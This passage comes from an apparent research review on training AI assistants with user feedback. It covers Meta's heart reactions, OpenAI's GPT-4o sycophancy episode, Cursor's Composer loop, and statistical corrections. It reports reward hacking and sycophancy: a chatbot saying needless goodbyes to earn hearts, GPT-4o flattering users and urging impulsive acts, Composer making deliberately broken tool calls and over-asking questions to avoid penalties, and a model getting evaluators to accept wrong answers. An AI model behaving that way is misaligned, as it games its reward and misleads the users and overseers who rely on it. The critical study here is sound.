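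Users' quick reactions could easily drift in opposite directions under these conditions. A thumbs-up for friendliness would become rarer as the appeal faded, while return visits, which are closer to wanting, could become more common. The trial can't confirm that return visits would increase, because the researchers decided when people talked to the model. But if this happened in a product, a team that trained on return visits would conclude that warmth was working better every week, while a team that trained on ratings would conclude that it was working worse. Four weeks with a warm version made no detectable difference on validated scales of emotional and social health compared with a formal one.

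The subject of conversation also affected the trend. Kirk and colleagues assigned half of the participants to discuss personal and emotional matters and the other half to discuss UK policy. Helpfulness ratings for the emotional conversations fell by 0.28 points a session relative to the political ones, or about five points over the month. So even helpfulness ratings, which held steady between the warm and formal versions, did not stay at their first-day level for every use. Participants gave all these ratings right after talking, so none is a considered judgment, and a change in participants' standards could have gone unnoticed.

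### Single sessions and misled evaluators

Most human experiments with assistants last one session. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, by Cheng and colleagues, had 1,604 participants in two experiments, and in one of them people discussed a real conflict from their own lives. People there rated flattering responses 9% higher in quality, which is a direct effect, y(B, A) − y(A, A). Training on such ratings would therefore reward flattery at the start, but we can't tell from one session whether the advantage would later grow or shrink, as the advantage of warmth did in the study by Kirk and colleagues. Warmth and flattery differ, so the trend for one is only a hint about the other. The participants' history was not blank either, since many people have used assistants that already flatter them.

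Cheng and colleagues also found that a single conversation with the sycophantic model made people more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the conflict. We can't tell from one session whether such changes last. If they lasted and accumulated, they would become standard change, and a person's considered judgment a week later would be more favourable to flattery than that of someone who had never been flattered.

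Wen and colleagues (2024) gave evaluators who supply training ratings a few minutes to decide whether a model's answers to reading-comprehension questions and programming problems were correct. Training on human approval made the model more convincing but no more accurate. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose by about 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programming problems.

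This is better understood as output shift than as reaction change, even though people approved of wrong answers more often than before. The evaluators had no long history with the trained model and had not become more lenient. The model had moved from mistakes that people notice to mistakes that they don't, such as errors in code that is hard to check. The classification depends on how finely the answers are sorted, because the approval rate for wrong answers as a whole rose, while the separate rates for obvious and well-hidden mistakes may have stayed the same. Reweighting old ratings to correct for the shift would work only if the old sample contained enough well-hidden mistakes, with correct labels. New ratings from the same hurried evaluators would have repeated the error, so a few minutes of checking can't always serve as the considered judgment.

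### From advertisements to assistants

Most of the large, long experiments concern advertising. They found that people took months to adapt, that heavy and light users adapted at different speeds, and that some of the effect came from people leaving. These findings should hold more widely because they don't depend on the product being an ad, but the size and direction of the learned effects may not hold outside advertising.

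Ads interrupt what a person came to do, so users lose little by learning to ignore them. Someone who ignores an assistant's answers has no reason to use it, so dissatisfied users may instead leave or check the answers more carefully. Clicking an ad also takes the user to something they want to see, whereas giving an answer a thumbs-up brings no immediate benefit. People who bother to give one may be a small and unusual group, and some of them may be trying to train the system, as the music experiment suggests.

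Google could also describe its changes with a few numbers, such as how many ads appeared and how relevant they were. That is probably one reason a single learning rate fitted ten different changes. But training changes the tone, length and accuracy of an assistant's answers and its willingness to disagree, all at once, and people may get used to each at a different pace. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, the appeal of warmth faded within weeks, while attachment grew and helpfulness hardly differed.

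The biggest difference between ads and assistants may be how easily people find out that they were given something bad. Someone who clicks on a poor ad sees a useless page a second later and learns to click less. That ad blindness makes poor ads less rewarding to show, which pushes the system back towards quality. An assistant's user learns the same lesson only if they discover that an answer was bad. A programmer will find out if their code crashes the next morning, but someone who acted on flattering advice about a quarrel may never hear the other side, and can keep giving a thumbs-up for years without learning a reason to stop.

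## Reports from AI systems trained on live user reactions

Meta, OpenAI and Cursor have each described training an assistant on the reactions of people who were using it for their own purposes. These accounts cover real use, which simulations do not, but the companies' own staff wrote them and chose what to measure and publish.

### Meta's heart reactions

People who use the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a message to leave a heart, and about 0.1% of its messages get one. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a model to predict these hearts, then trained the chatbot to earn more of them.

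The team trained the predictor on a million examples, raising the share with hearts to 10% because hearts are so rare. On 5,000 later conversations, the predictor had an 85% chance of scoring a message with a heart above one without. The team also checked whether the predictor could forecast how releasing a new version of the chatbot would affect hearts. They collected the answers of ten earlier versions to the same 10,000 prompts, averaged the predictor's scores for each version, and compared each average with the change in hearts when Meta had tested that version on live users. The correlation was 0.95. Meta had not directly optimised any of the ten versions for hearts.

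The team then trained three versions of a chatbot with 70 billion parameters. It rewarded all three for helpfulness and safety, using scores from two other models trained on annotators' preferences. It also rewarded two of the versions for predicted hearts. Meta assigned users to the versions at random and collected at least a million prompts for each.

| Measure | No reward for hearts | Small reward | Large reward |
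|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on predicted hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Hearts per million messages | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Average score from the heart predictor | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose by 9.7% with the small reward and 28% with the large one, most of all in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The chatbot's tone became more cheerful, but its answers stayed about the same length. Both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the first version. People often leave a heart as they finish a conversation, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have a heart. With the large reward, the chatbot sometimes said goodbye turn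 after turn to someone who had not tried to leave.

The goodbyes are the most obvious fault but probably explain little of the gain. If messages containing "bye" kept earning hearts at twice the average rate, raising their share from 0.72% to 2.8% would add only about 2% to the total. Most of the 28% gain must have come from other changes, such as the warmer tone or closing remarks that don't use the word. A filter that removed every needless "bye" would leave those changes in place, and Meta would still have to find out whether they made people better off.

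Han and colleagues put the loss of helpfulness at 4% and 16%. These percentages are hard to interpret because the score has no natural zero, so adding the same amount to every score would change the percentages but not the gaps between scores. In the kind of model Meta used, a gap of g implies that annotators would prefer the higher-scoring answer with probability 1/(1 + e^(−g)). The drop of 0.25 suggests they would choose the original chatbot's answer over the most heart-trained one about 56% of the time, and the drop of 0.07 suggests about 52%. The loss could be larger, because all three versions were also trained to score well on this same helpfulness model, and the paper reports the model's scores instead of new ratings from annotators.

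### Why a valid signal can stop being valid

Meta could predict hearts from the chatbot's words, with a correlation of 0.95, but this isn't evidence that hearts match what people would think on reflection. After training, the prediction of hearts still worked tolerably well. The predictor's average score rose by 18% for one heart-trained version and 33% for the other, while hearts actually rose by 9.7% and 28%. Both shortfalls are within the paper's margins of error, and the comparison is rough because the predictor was trained on data with an inflated share of hearts. But the connection between hearts and helpfulness weakened, at least as Meta's helpfulness model scored it.

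The correlation between hearts and helpfulness across earlier versions of a chatbot depends on how those versions happened to differ. Suppose hearts depend equally on how helpful and how warm a message is. If engineers had spent two years improving helpfulness without changing the tone, the more helpful versions would have earned more hearts, and hearts would have looked like a very good measure of helpfulness. But a chatbot trained on hearts is rewarded just as much for added warmth, which is often easier to produce, since adding an exclamation mark is easier than adding a correct fact. Hearts can then rise while helpfulness falls, even though people still react to helpfulness and warmth as they did before.

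Meta's predictor made this more likely. Users left hearts on factual answers they thought were correct, but Han and colleagues found that the predictor was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones. Training therefore could not reward accuracy even as much as users did, which was only a little. It could reward farewells, which were uncommon but over-represented among messages with hearts. The covariance formula of Shapira and colleagues predicts that a behaviour will grow when it is over-represented in this way.

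Meta also had evidence that hearts were associated with lasting satisfaction. New users whose rate of giving hearts was ten percentage points higher on their first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in days 8 to 14, after adjusting for how much they had used the chatbot. The same difference in thumbs-up rate was associated with 5% higher odds. But people who already like a chatbot may both leave more hearts and come back more often, in which case getting more hearts from them would not make them return.

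This association has the same weakness as the correlation of 0.95, because it describes hearts that people gave before Meta trained the chatbot to get them. A heart that someone leaves after getting the help they needed may well predict a return visit, but one that the chatbot elicits by saying goodbye too early might predict that the person won't come back.

Even if hearts did cause people to return, the effect would be tiny. The larger reward raised the rate of hearts by 0.028 percentage points. If every ten-point increase raised the odds of returning by 8%, this one would raise them by about 0.02%. Meta randomly assigned people to versions, so it could have compared their return rates directly, but the paper reports only hearts for the live test and leaves training on retention and trust to future work.

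Random assignment rules out outside drift as an explanation for the differences between the three versions. Output shift is enough to explain them, because the chatbot's words changed in ways the team could count. The team didn't test whether a live loop corrects itself, since the study covers only one round of training, on hearts people had given to earlier versions. As a correction, Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is also high.

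### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI chose between user reactions and the opinion of its own experts when it updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, in April 2025. It finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had concluded that the model was behaving badly, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI reported that the updated model had flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

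OpenAI's update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including an additional reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, changes to the chatbot's memory, and fresher training data. OpenAI's early assessment was that together these changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The company has not published results from the same training with only the thumbs reward removed, so it is unclear how much of the flattery came from that reward. The AI newsletter Interconnects gave a reason to suspect it, arguing that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and labels the answer. Shapira and colleagues later made a similar conjecture.

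Before releasing the update, OpenAI had conflicting results from three kinds of check. Automated tests generally looked good, but none of the tests required for a release measured sycophancy. In A/B tests, the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

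Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) give a fuller account in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, based on New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Four of them said that users in the A/B test preferred the new version's answers and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had objected that the model was too eager to prolong conversations and praise the user.

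The return visits matter because a developer who distrusts thumbs-ups might well count return visits instead. Here they matched the other user reactions, and the warning came from people who had spent time with the model and knew how OpenAI wanted it to behave. Their view was closer to a considered judgment than anything in the A/B test, although they were staff rather than users.

Complaints began as soon as the update reached everyone, which seems to contradict the A/B test. Users may have liked each flattering answer but disliked the overall personality once they thought about it. The people who complain in public may differ from the average user. Or some users may have enjoyed the flattery at first and tired of it within days, which would be reaction change. OpenAI spent the weekend watching "early usage and internal signals, including user feedback", but it has not published daily thumbs-up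 rates, which would help distinguish these explanations.

The rollback fixed only part of the problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the restored version, from late March, was also sycophantic, and that OpenAI kept it because it did not want to lose recent gains in mathematics, science and coding. They describe ChatGPT as an echo chamber for some people throughout that spring and summer, until OpenAI made the less agreeable GPT-5 the default model in August. The Times also found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Those cases cannot show how often the chatbot caused the crisis, but a thumbs-up rate would not reveal this kind of harm.

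OpenAI had also relied on user reactions before the April update. *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025) reproduces a Wall Street Journal report on a method called "local user preference optimization" inside the company. ChatGPT showed people pairs of answers millions of times a day, and OpenAI used their choices to train GPT-4o. According to people who worked on the model, early versions trained heavily on these choices hardly improved on tests of science or reasoning but did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public site where visitors choose between two models' answers. Some staff had warned that overusing such signals could make the model unsafe.

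### What OpenAI has said since

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would treat behaviour problems, including those of personality and reliability, as reasons to block a release even when A/B tests look good. It promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to expert testers and let volunteers try some models early. In its first post about the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also said it would change how it uses feedback so as to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction".

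OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) said the company had changed how it used feedback and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness. It also said OpenAI pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, which it treats as a sign that they find ChatGPT useful. Return visits are still a signal that is easy to collect, and the April update had done well on them. Research by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab found that extended daily use was associated with worse outcomes for users. This association may not be causal, since people who are already struggling may use a chatbot more, but it makes frequent return visits a doubtful sign of benefit.

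OpenAI soon faced commercial pressure in the opposite direction. In October 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT circulated a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. In December, according to the Journal's report in Low, chief executive Sam Altman told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". OpenAI told the newspaper that it had adjusted its training to keep these signals from becoming too powerful, and that it balanced them with expert review.

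OpenAI has since retired GPT-4o. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, from October 2026, reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-5 reduced sycophancy by more than two-thirds compared with its predecessor. It also describes a new test that OpenAI built with advice from more than 80 licensed mental-health experts, and mentions outside studies that found later models safer in conversations about delusions. These results suggest that experts' considered judgments now have more influence on releases. OpenAI has not said how much weight user reactions carry in training, or how it checks what a thumbs-up currently means.

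### Cursor's five-hour loop

Cursor retrains its coding agent, Composer, much more often, in a cycle that takes about five hours, according to a March 2026 post by Jackson and colleagues. Each cycle begins with billions of tokens, or fragments of text, from people's sessions with the current version. Cursor's software converts users' responses into rewards, and training adjusts the model to earn more of them. If the new version passes a set of automated tests without a significant decline, Cursor releases it and starts again.

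The speed keeps the training data *on-policy*, meaning that the data comes from the same version of the model that is being trained, or nearly the same one. Jackson and colleagues argue that older data would increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. The experiments with simulated judges support this argument, since a proxy given labels on recent outputs did better than one given labels only on early outputs.

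In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. The post doesn't give margins of error or the length of the test. The delay before a response also fell by 10.3%, so shorter waits, rather than better code, may explain some of the drop in complaints.

Jackson and colleagues also describe two ways training went wrong. A coding agent calls tools, for example to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any training example that contained an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because a discarded example carried no penalty. If success earns 1 point and failure loses 1, for example, an attempt with a 30% chance of success is worth −0.4 points on average, while a broken call is worth 0. Cursor removed this advantage by counting broken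 calls as bad examples.

In the second exploit, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so it could not lose points for code it had not written. Programmers often want a clarifying question when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never penalised Composer for asking too often. The share of responses with edits fell steeply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward function, which stabilised the behaviour.

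### Do live loops correct themselves?

Jackson and colleagues believe that real users make exploits harder to sustain. A model that cheats on a simulated coding task gets a higher score, and there may be nothing outside the benchmark to expose it. In a real codebase, the person waiting for the work will complain or undo a bad edit. The company can then treat the exploit as a bug report and fix the reward. Because the company releases a new version every few hours, the fix can reach users the same day.

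There are good reasons to hold this view. On-policy data prevent one kind of staleness, because developers don't have to interpret today's outputs using reactions to last month's. Programmers also face the consequences of the code they keep. The worst version of GPT-4o lasted only a few days, largely because the public found it absurd.

But Cursor's staff had to correct the training loop in both exploits. In each case the reward taught Composer the bad habit, and further training on the same reward would have strengthened it. Cursor discovered the excess questions by monitoring the agent's behaviour, and does not report in its post that users' complaints led it to either exploit. Frequent retraining probably made the fall in edits visible sooner, but someone still had to recognise it as a fault. A company can also report only the exploits it has found, so a post of this kind can't show what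 proportion are found.

Jackson and colleagues argue that increasing the reward makes a better model "if our reward truly captures what users want". Fresh clicks can't show whether it does, because they contain no information about what users would endorse on reflection. A training loop can therefore use data that are five hours old even if nobody has checked for a year whether the reward matches what users want.

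Whether this matters depends on how long faults take to show. Suppose that 10 of every 100 edits have faults that the programmer sees within the hour, and 5 have faults that appear weeks later. Programmers keep 90 edits, of which 85 are sound. If training reduces the visible faults to 4 but raises the hidden ones to 12, programmers keep 96 edits, of which 84 are sound. The kept-edit rate would have risen by six points while the code got slightly worse, even though every cycle's data was current. These numbers are invented, and nothing in Cursor's post suggests that Composer developed this way, but the measures in the post could not rule it out.

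Keeping the data on-policy makes slow judgments harder to use. If Cursor releases a version every five hours, a bug that a programmer discovers after a week came from a model about 34 versions old. The company could still use that discovery to check how good kept edits are, but training on it would make the data off-policy.

Longer tasks may bring users' reactions closer to their considered judgments. Jackson and colleagues expect coding agents to work in the background for hours, so users will respond less often but will judge a complete result. But longer tasks will also make it harder to see which step caused a bad result. In describing its later model Composer 2.5, Cursor says that one error among hundreds of tool calls barely affects the final reward. It therefore added text hints at the point of the mistake and trained the model on the corrected probabilities for that step alone.

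Harm to a small minority is even less likely to correct itself. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that after releasing GPT-5, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be about 560,000 people. That share is almost thirty times smaller than the 2% of users whom Williams and colleagues' simulated chatbot learned to single out, so an average across all users would be even less likely to reveal harm to these people.

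The cases support a limited version of Cursor's claim, that companies with live users and attentive staff repair conspicuous failures quickly. The history of GPT-4o is evidence against a stronger version. OpenAI withdrew the widely noticed update but restored a milder version of the same fault, which stayed in use for months. The method may work better for coding than for conversation, since many bad edits eventually break something, but Cursor would need to follow edits for weeks to show that.

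### Whether people's reactions changed

None of the three companies has published a measurement of how training changed what users' reactions mean. Han and colleagues give one overall rate of heart reactions for each version in the test, but they don't give the test's length or daily rates. Novelty might explain some of the 28% increase, as it explained part of the appeal of warm assistants in the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues.

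A breakdown by day might not have helped much. With a million prompts per version and so few hearts, the margin of error on the 28% increase is about nine percentage points. If the increase had been 37% in the first half of the test and half that in the second, the difference would have been only just large enough to detect, even assuming, as the paper does, that every prompt is independent. One person can contribute many prompts, so the true uncertainty is probably greater.

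Cursor's post reports none of the comparisons that would separate changes in programmers' habits from changes in the agent itself.

OpenAI came closest to naming the problem. In its first post on GPT-4o, the company wrote that it "did not fully account for how users' interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time". That could refer to changes in people's reactions, or to harm from flattery that builds up over many conversations. The post has no data on either.

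Many users complained that GPT-5 was cold, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. These users may have come to expect warmth after months with GPT-4o, as users do in one version of the flattery example. They may equally have preferred a warm assistant from the start and stayed with ChatGPT because it was one. To tell which, OpenAI would have needed to compare people who differed only in the model they had used before.

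For a short time in April 2025, OpenAI may have had the two groups of users it needed to measure how earlier exposure to flattery changes people's reactions. Its A/B test had given the flattering version of its model to some users and not to others, and on 25 April everyone received it. If OpenAI had chosen the test group at random, any difference between the two groups' thumbs-up rates that weekend would have shown the effect of the earlier exposure. OpenAI doesn't mention such a comparison in either of its posts on the episode.

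## Correcting a cheap signal with a small sample of fresh judgments

Medical researchers and economists have long used quick measurements in place of slow ones. A cancer trial may need years to show whether a drug prolongs life but only months to show whether it shrinks tumours, so researchers use tumour size as a *surrogate* for survival. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) explains when a researcher can combine surrogates from a new experiment with older records that link those surrogates to the slow outcome. The surrogate index is the average slow outcome among people in the older records with the same surrogates and background characteristics. A proxy mapping is a surrogate index in which clicks are the surrogates and considered judgment is the slow outcome.

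### When an old mapping still works

Suppose a developer randomly assigns users to an old model, A, or a new one, B, and records only their clicks. To estimate B's effect on considered approval, the developer applies an old proxy mapping to both groups and compares the average predictions. Athey and colleagues show that this gives the right answer, apart from sampling error, under two conditions:

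- *Surrogacy*: for outputs with the same cheap signals and background characteristics, judgments do not depend on whether A or B produced them. The signals then carry the new model's whole effect on judgments.
- *Comparability*: outputs with the same signals and background receive the same judgments, on average, in the old records as in the new experiment. The old records must also include every combination of signals and background that the new experiment produces.

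*Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) points out that surrogacy requires a relation to stay the same across the two groups of an experiment, while comparability requires that same relation to hold across datasets.

The flattery example violates surrogacy badly. Before training, users endorse 77% of the answers that get a thumbs-up and 83% of the rest, because flattering answers attract more thumbs-ups. Training raises the thumbs-up rate from 52% to 55%. A mapping that uses only thumbs-ups predicts that the share of endorsed answers will fall from 80% to 79.8%, but it falls to 50%. The mapping misses this drop because training changed people's judgments by adding flattery, and a thumbs-up doesn't record whether an answer was flattering.

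Athey and colleagues give a similar example from advertising. When the old records come from informative ads, people who click are more likely to buy. Clickbait also gets clicks, but without creating interest in the product, so a mapping based on clicks alone will overrate clickbait. Adding a second signal, such as time spent on the seller's website, will probably reduce the error. In the flattery example, a mapping that also used the kind of answer would correctly predict 50%.

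The five causes of staleness affect the two conditions differently. To separate the conditions, the last column compares the old records only with people who still use model A.

| Cause | Surrogacy, between users of A and B today | Comparability, between the old records and A's users today |
|---|---|---|
| Output shift | Fails if the mapping's inputs miss a difference between A's and B's outputs | Holds, but the records may lack kinds of output that only B produces |
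| Reaction change | Fails if B's users have learned habits that A's users haven't | Fails if A's users have also changed their habits |
| Audience change | Can fail if B drives some users away | Fails if today's users differ from earlier ones in ways the inputs miss |
| Standard change | Fails if B has changed its users' standards | Fails if the standards of A's users have changed too |
| Outside drift | Usually holds, because both groups live through the same events | Fails |

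A developer who collects judgments from both groups can learn something about why the old mapping fails. If it still works for A's users but not for B's, the new model is responsible. If it has failed equally for both, the likely cause is outside drift or the lingering influence of earlier models. Athey and colleagues prove that without slow outcomes in the new experiment, it is impossible to tell from the data whether the relation has changed.

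The researchers tested the surrogate index on a randomised trial of a Californian job-training programme with nine years of follow-up. In one location, Riverside, the programme raised average employment over the nine years by 6.4 percentage points. The researchers set aside Riverside's long-term outcomes and built an index from three other locations. The estimated effect was 1.1 points using only the first three months of data, and 6.1 points using 18 months. Averaging the effect over those 18 months would have given 11.7 points, because the effect faded later. The researchers then used the long-term outcomes to test surrogacy, by checking whether assignment to the programme still predicted employment among people with the same surrogates. Assignment clearly did still predict employment when the surrogates covered nine months or less.

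Technology companies have had mixed experience with such methods. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the conclusions of a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most participants thought that short-term and long-term effects rarely point in opposite directions. At Netflix, for example, decisions based on two weeks of data would have matched those based on two months of data in 95% of 200 tests. But these companies mostly want to predict business outcomes such as daily use, which short tests measure directly, so their success is weak evidence that such methods can predict considered judgments.

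The experts did expect more reversals when a change affects content quality. Facebook removed some quality filters, including those against clickbait, for a random group of users. These users were more active on most measures after a month, but less active after two years. Training on clicks is also likely to change quality, so the general rule is only partly reassuring.

One workshop participant described how acting on a surrogate can ruin it. A company finds that people who are active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60, so it sends everyone a notification every seven days. More people open the app on day 7, but their visits no longer indicate lasting interest. Even without the notifications, people with more free time may both click more and stay longer. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that ignoring such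 shared causes inflates estimates of long-term effects, and that short-term engagement can rise while retention falls. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) develops a different method for when researchers cannot observe the shared cause.

### Adding a correction from fresh judgments

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in 2023, requires neither surrogacy nor comparability. It instead requires fresh judgments on a random sample of current outputs. To estimate how many of the current policy's outputs people would endorse, a developer takes four steps:

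1. Apply the proxy mapping to a large number of outputs that nobody has judged, and average its predictions.
2. Collect considered judgments on a small random sample of outputs from the same policy and the same users.
3. In that sample, subtract the mapping's prediction from each judgment and average the differences. This average is the correction term.
4. Add the correction term to the average from the first step.

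Let Y be a judgment, f the mapping's prediction for the same output, n the number of judged outputs and N the number of unjudged ones. The estimate is

(average of f over the N unjudged outputs) + (average of Y − f over the n judged outputs)

In the flattery example, the old mapping predicts that users would endorse 79.8% of the new answers. In a random sample of those answers, users would endorse about 50%, so the correction term is about −30 points and the corrected estimate is about 50%. The correction cancels the mapping's average error, so the estimate is right on average however poor the mapping is.

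A good mapping makes the estimate more precise. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, give its variance as

σ_f²/N + σ_ε²/n

Here σ_f² is the variance of the predictions and σ_ε² is the variance of the differences between judgments and predictions. With millions of unjudged outputs, the first term almost disappears. The precision then depends on how many judgments the developer has and how closely the predictions follow them.

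*PPI++* (2023) adds a weight, λ, that controls how much the estimate relies on the mapping:

(average of Y) + λ · (average of f over unjudged outputs − average of f over judged outputs)

If the judged outputs happen to have higher predictions than the rest, their judgments are probably also higher than usual, and the second term lowers the estimate to compensate. Setting λ to 1 gives the original method and setting it to 0 ignores the mapping. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed weight, and the weight with the lowest variance is

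λ* = Cov(Y, f) / ((1 + n/N) · σ_f²)

With this weight and a very large N, the variance of the estimate is σ_Y²(1 − R²)/n, where σ_Y² is the variance of the judgments and R² is the squared correlation between predictions and judgments. A mapping with an R² of 0.5 therefore halves the number of judgments a developer needs to reach a given variance.

Suppose a developer has 200 judgments and a very large unjudged sample, and that people endorsed 60% of the judged outputs, so the variance of the judgments is 0.24.

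| Mapping | Share of variance explained | Standard error | Judgments needed for the same precision without a mapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.035 | 200 |
| Fresh | 50% | 0.024 | 400 |
| Decayed | 10% | 0.033 | 222 |

When the mapping decays, the estimate becomes less precise but stays unbiased. The developer must lower the weight, λ, because its best value has dropped to about 0.45. If the developer kept λ at 1 and the decayed mapping's predictions still varied as much as before, the standard error would be 0.036, slightly worse than with no mapping.

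Clicks may predict considered judgments poorly even when the mapping between them is new. In Evans and colleagues' test on political statements, fast judgments reduced the squared error in predicting slow ones by only about 10%. If clicks do no better, even a very large number of them will only slightly reduce the number of considered judgments a developer needs.

Developers can also overestimate the benefit if they choose the weight using the same judged sample. *No Free Lunch* (2025) shows that the standard formula then always gives a lower variance than judgments alone would, even if the mapping is worthless. This false reduction averages about 0.5% with 200 judgments but 5% with 20, so the error matters most when developers divide a small sample among many groups of users.

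Chen and colleagues show that when people judge two versions of a model on the same prompts, the number of fresh judgments saved depends on how well the mapping predicts the difference between each pair of judgments. A mapping might accurately predict that people are happier with answers to cooking questions than to legal ones. That would help to estimate overall approval, but not to decide which version gives better legal advice.

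### Reusing an old correction

A developer who saves money by calculating the correction term once and applying it to every later batch of clicks can get wrong estimates, because further training can change the mapping's error. Suppose the mapping's predictions were originally 0.05 too high, so the developer subtracts 0.05 from each new average. After further training, the predictions are 0.15 too high. If they now average 0.70, the developer will report that people would endorse 65% of outputs, when the true figure is 55%.

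Adding more clicks would make the average prediction more precise, to about 0.0003 with a million new clicks, but would not reduce this error of 0.10. Participants in the workshop that Sigerson and colleagues describe had seen a similar problem with surrogate indices, which often give much narrower confidence intervals than the long-term outcome itself. Those intervals leave out any error in the assumptions behind the index.

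Even 24 fresh judgments are useful here. Used without any clicks, they have a standard error of about 0.10, so they would typically be about as accurate as the old correction with unlimited clicks. With 200 fresh judgments and a mapping that had decayed to a tenth, the standard error would be a third as large.

A fresh correction term still repairs only the average. If training uses the mapping's predictions as rewards, subtracting 0.15 from all of them leaves every answer's ranking unchanged, so the policy will learn the same behaviour as before. To stop rewarding flattery, the developer has to re-anchor the mapping so that it predicts less approval for flattering answers in particular. Prediction-powered inference can help with this too. The developer chooses the new mapping's parameters to minimise

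(loss on real judgments) + λ · (loss on predicted judgments of unjudged outputs − loss on predicted judgments of judged outputs)

The predicted judgments can come from the old mapping or from another model. As before, the last term removes the average error they would otherwise introduce.

### How errors pass from one round to the next

Re-anchoring repeatedly creates another source of error, because each sample of judgments is about answers from a policy that earlier samples helped to shape. Suppose that, by chance, the people in the first sample are unusually fond of short answers. The new mapping will reward brevity too much, training will shorten the answers, and the people in the second sample will judge those shorter answers. If the developer calculates the uncertainty from the second sample alone, the result will leave out the uncertainty that the first sample contributed.

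*Statistical Inference under Performativity*, which appeared in 2025, works out how this uncertainty accumulates over repeated retraining. For a mapping with a single parameter, let V be the variance of the estimate multiplied by the number of judgments per round, and let Σ be the part that comes from the current sample. Then

V in the next round = g² · V + Σ

The factor g is how far the next fit moves when the deployed parameter moves by one unit. In the earlier coin example g is 0.25, and if Σ stays constant, V settles about 7% above Σ. A developer who ignored the earlier rounds would report 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value about 94% of the time, a difference that hardly matters. If g were 0.9, V would settle at more than five times Σ, and the same intervals would contain the true value only 61% of the time.

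The paper adapts prediction-powered inference to this loop. In each round, the method draws both the judged and the unjudged sample from the latest deployment and sets a new weight to minimise the variance given the weights already used. The same model can supply the predictions throughout, since each round has its own correction.

In a simulation with 2,000 unjudged cases per round, the predictions had a systematic error of 0.2. The intervals still approached their intended 90% coverage as the judged sample grew, and the method with the tuned weight had the narrowest intervals. But the simulated feedback was very weak, so the experiment tested the correction for poor predictions much more than the allowance for earlier rounds.

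The extended version of *Statistical Inference under Performativity* tests that allowance in four simulated settings, each repeated 10,000 times. Two involve audience change, because a lender's model sets interest rates and higher rates drive away safer borrowers. In the third, predictions of pupils' success determine who gets extra support, and that support changes their results. In the fourth, a small program sends questions to a language model's fast or slow mode and learns from whichever mode produced the best of five answers. This is output shift, because sending more questions to one mode gives it more chances to produce the best answer.

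The table gives the percentage of intended 95% intervals that contained the performatively stable model.

| Setting | Average size of g | One fit, never repeated | Repeated, counting only the latest round's uncertainty | Repeated, counting all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending, weak feedback | 0.01 | 82% | 95% | 95% |
| Lending, strong feedback | 0.57 | 4% | 92% | 97% |
| School support | 0.13 | 80% | 96% | 97% |
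| Fast or slow mode | 0.07 | 85% | 99% | 99% |

Intervals in the last two columns include an extra margin because retraining may not have fully converged, so some have coverage above 95%. Without that margin, the intervals for the current round's own target under strong feedback had 89% coverage when they ignored earlier rounds and 95% when they included them. The simple formula above also gives 89% when g is 0.57.

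In all four settings, treating the first fit as final caused far more error than ignoring inherited uncertainty. This suggests that developers should first make sure they re-anchor at all, then account for inherited uncertainty when feedback is strong. But these are simulations, so they don't show how large g is for a real assistant.

Measuring g is also difficult. If the developer doesn't already know how the data depend on the model, the method requires deploying a slightly altered version of the model for each parameter in each round. A company could do this for a mapping with five parameters, but not for a language model with billions.

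### Surveys and the people who answer them

Prediction-powered inference assumes that the judged outputs are a random sample, but companies often collect judgments through satisfaction surveys. Most people ignore these surveys, and those who answer may differ from those who don't.

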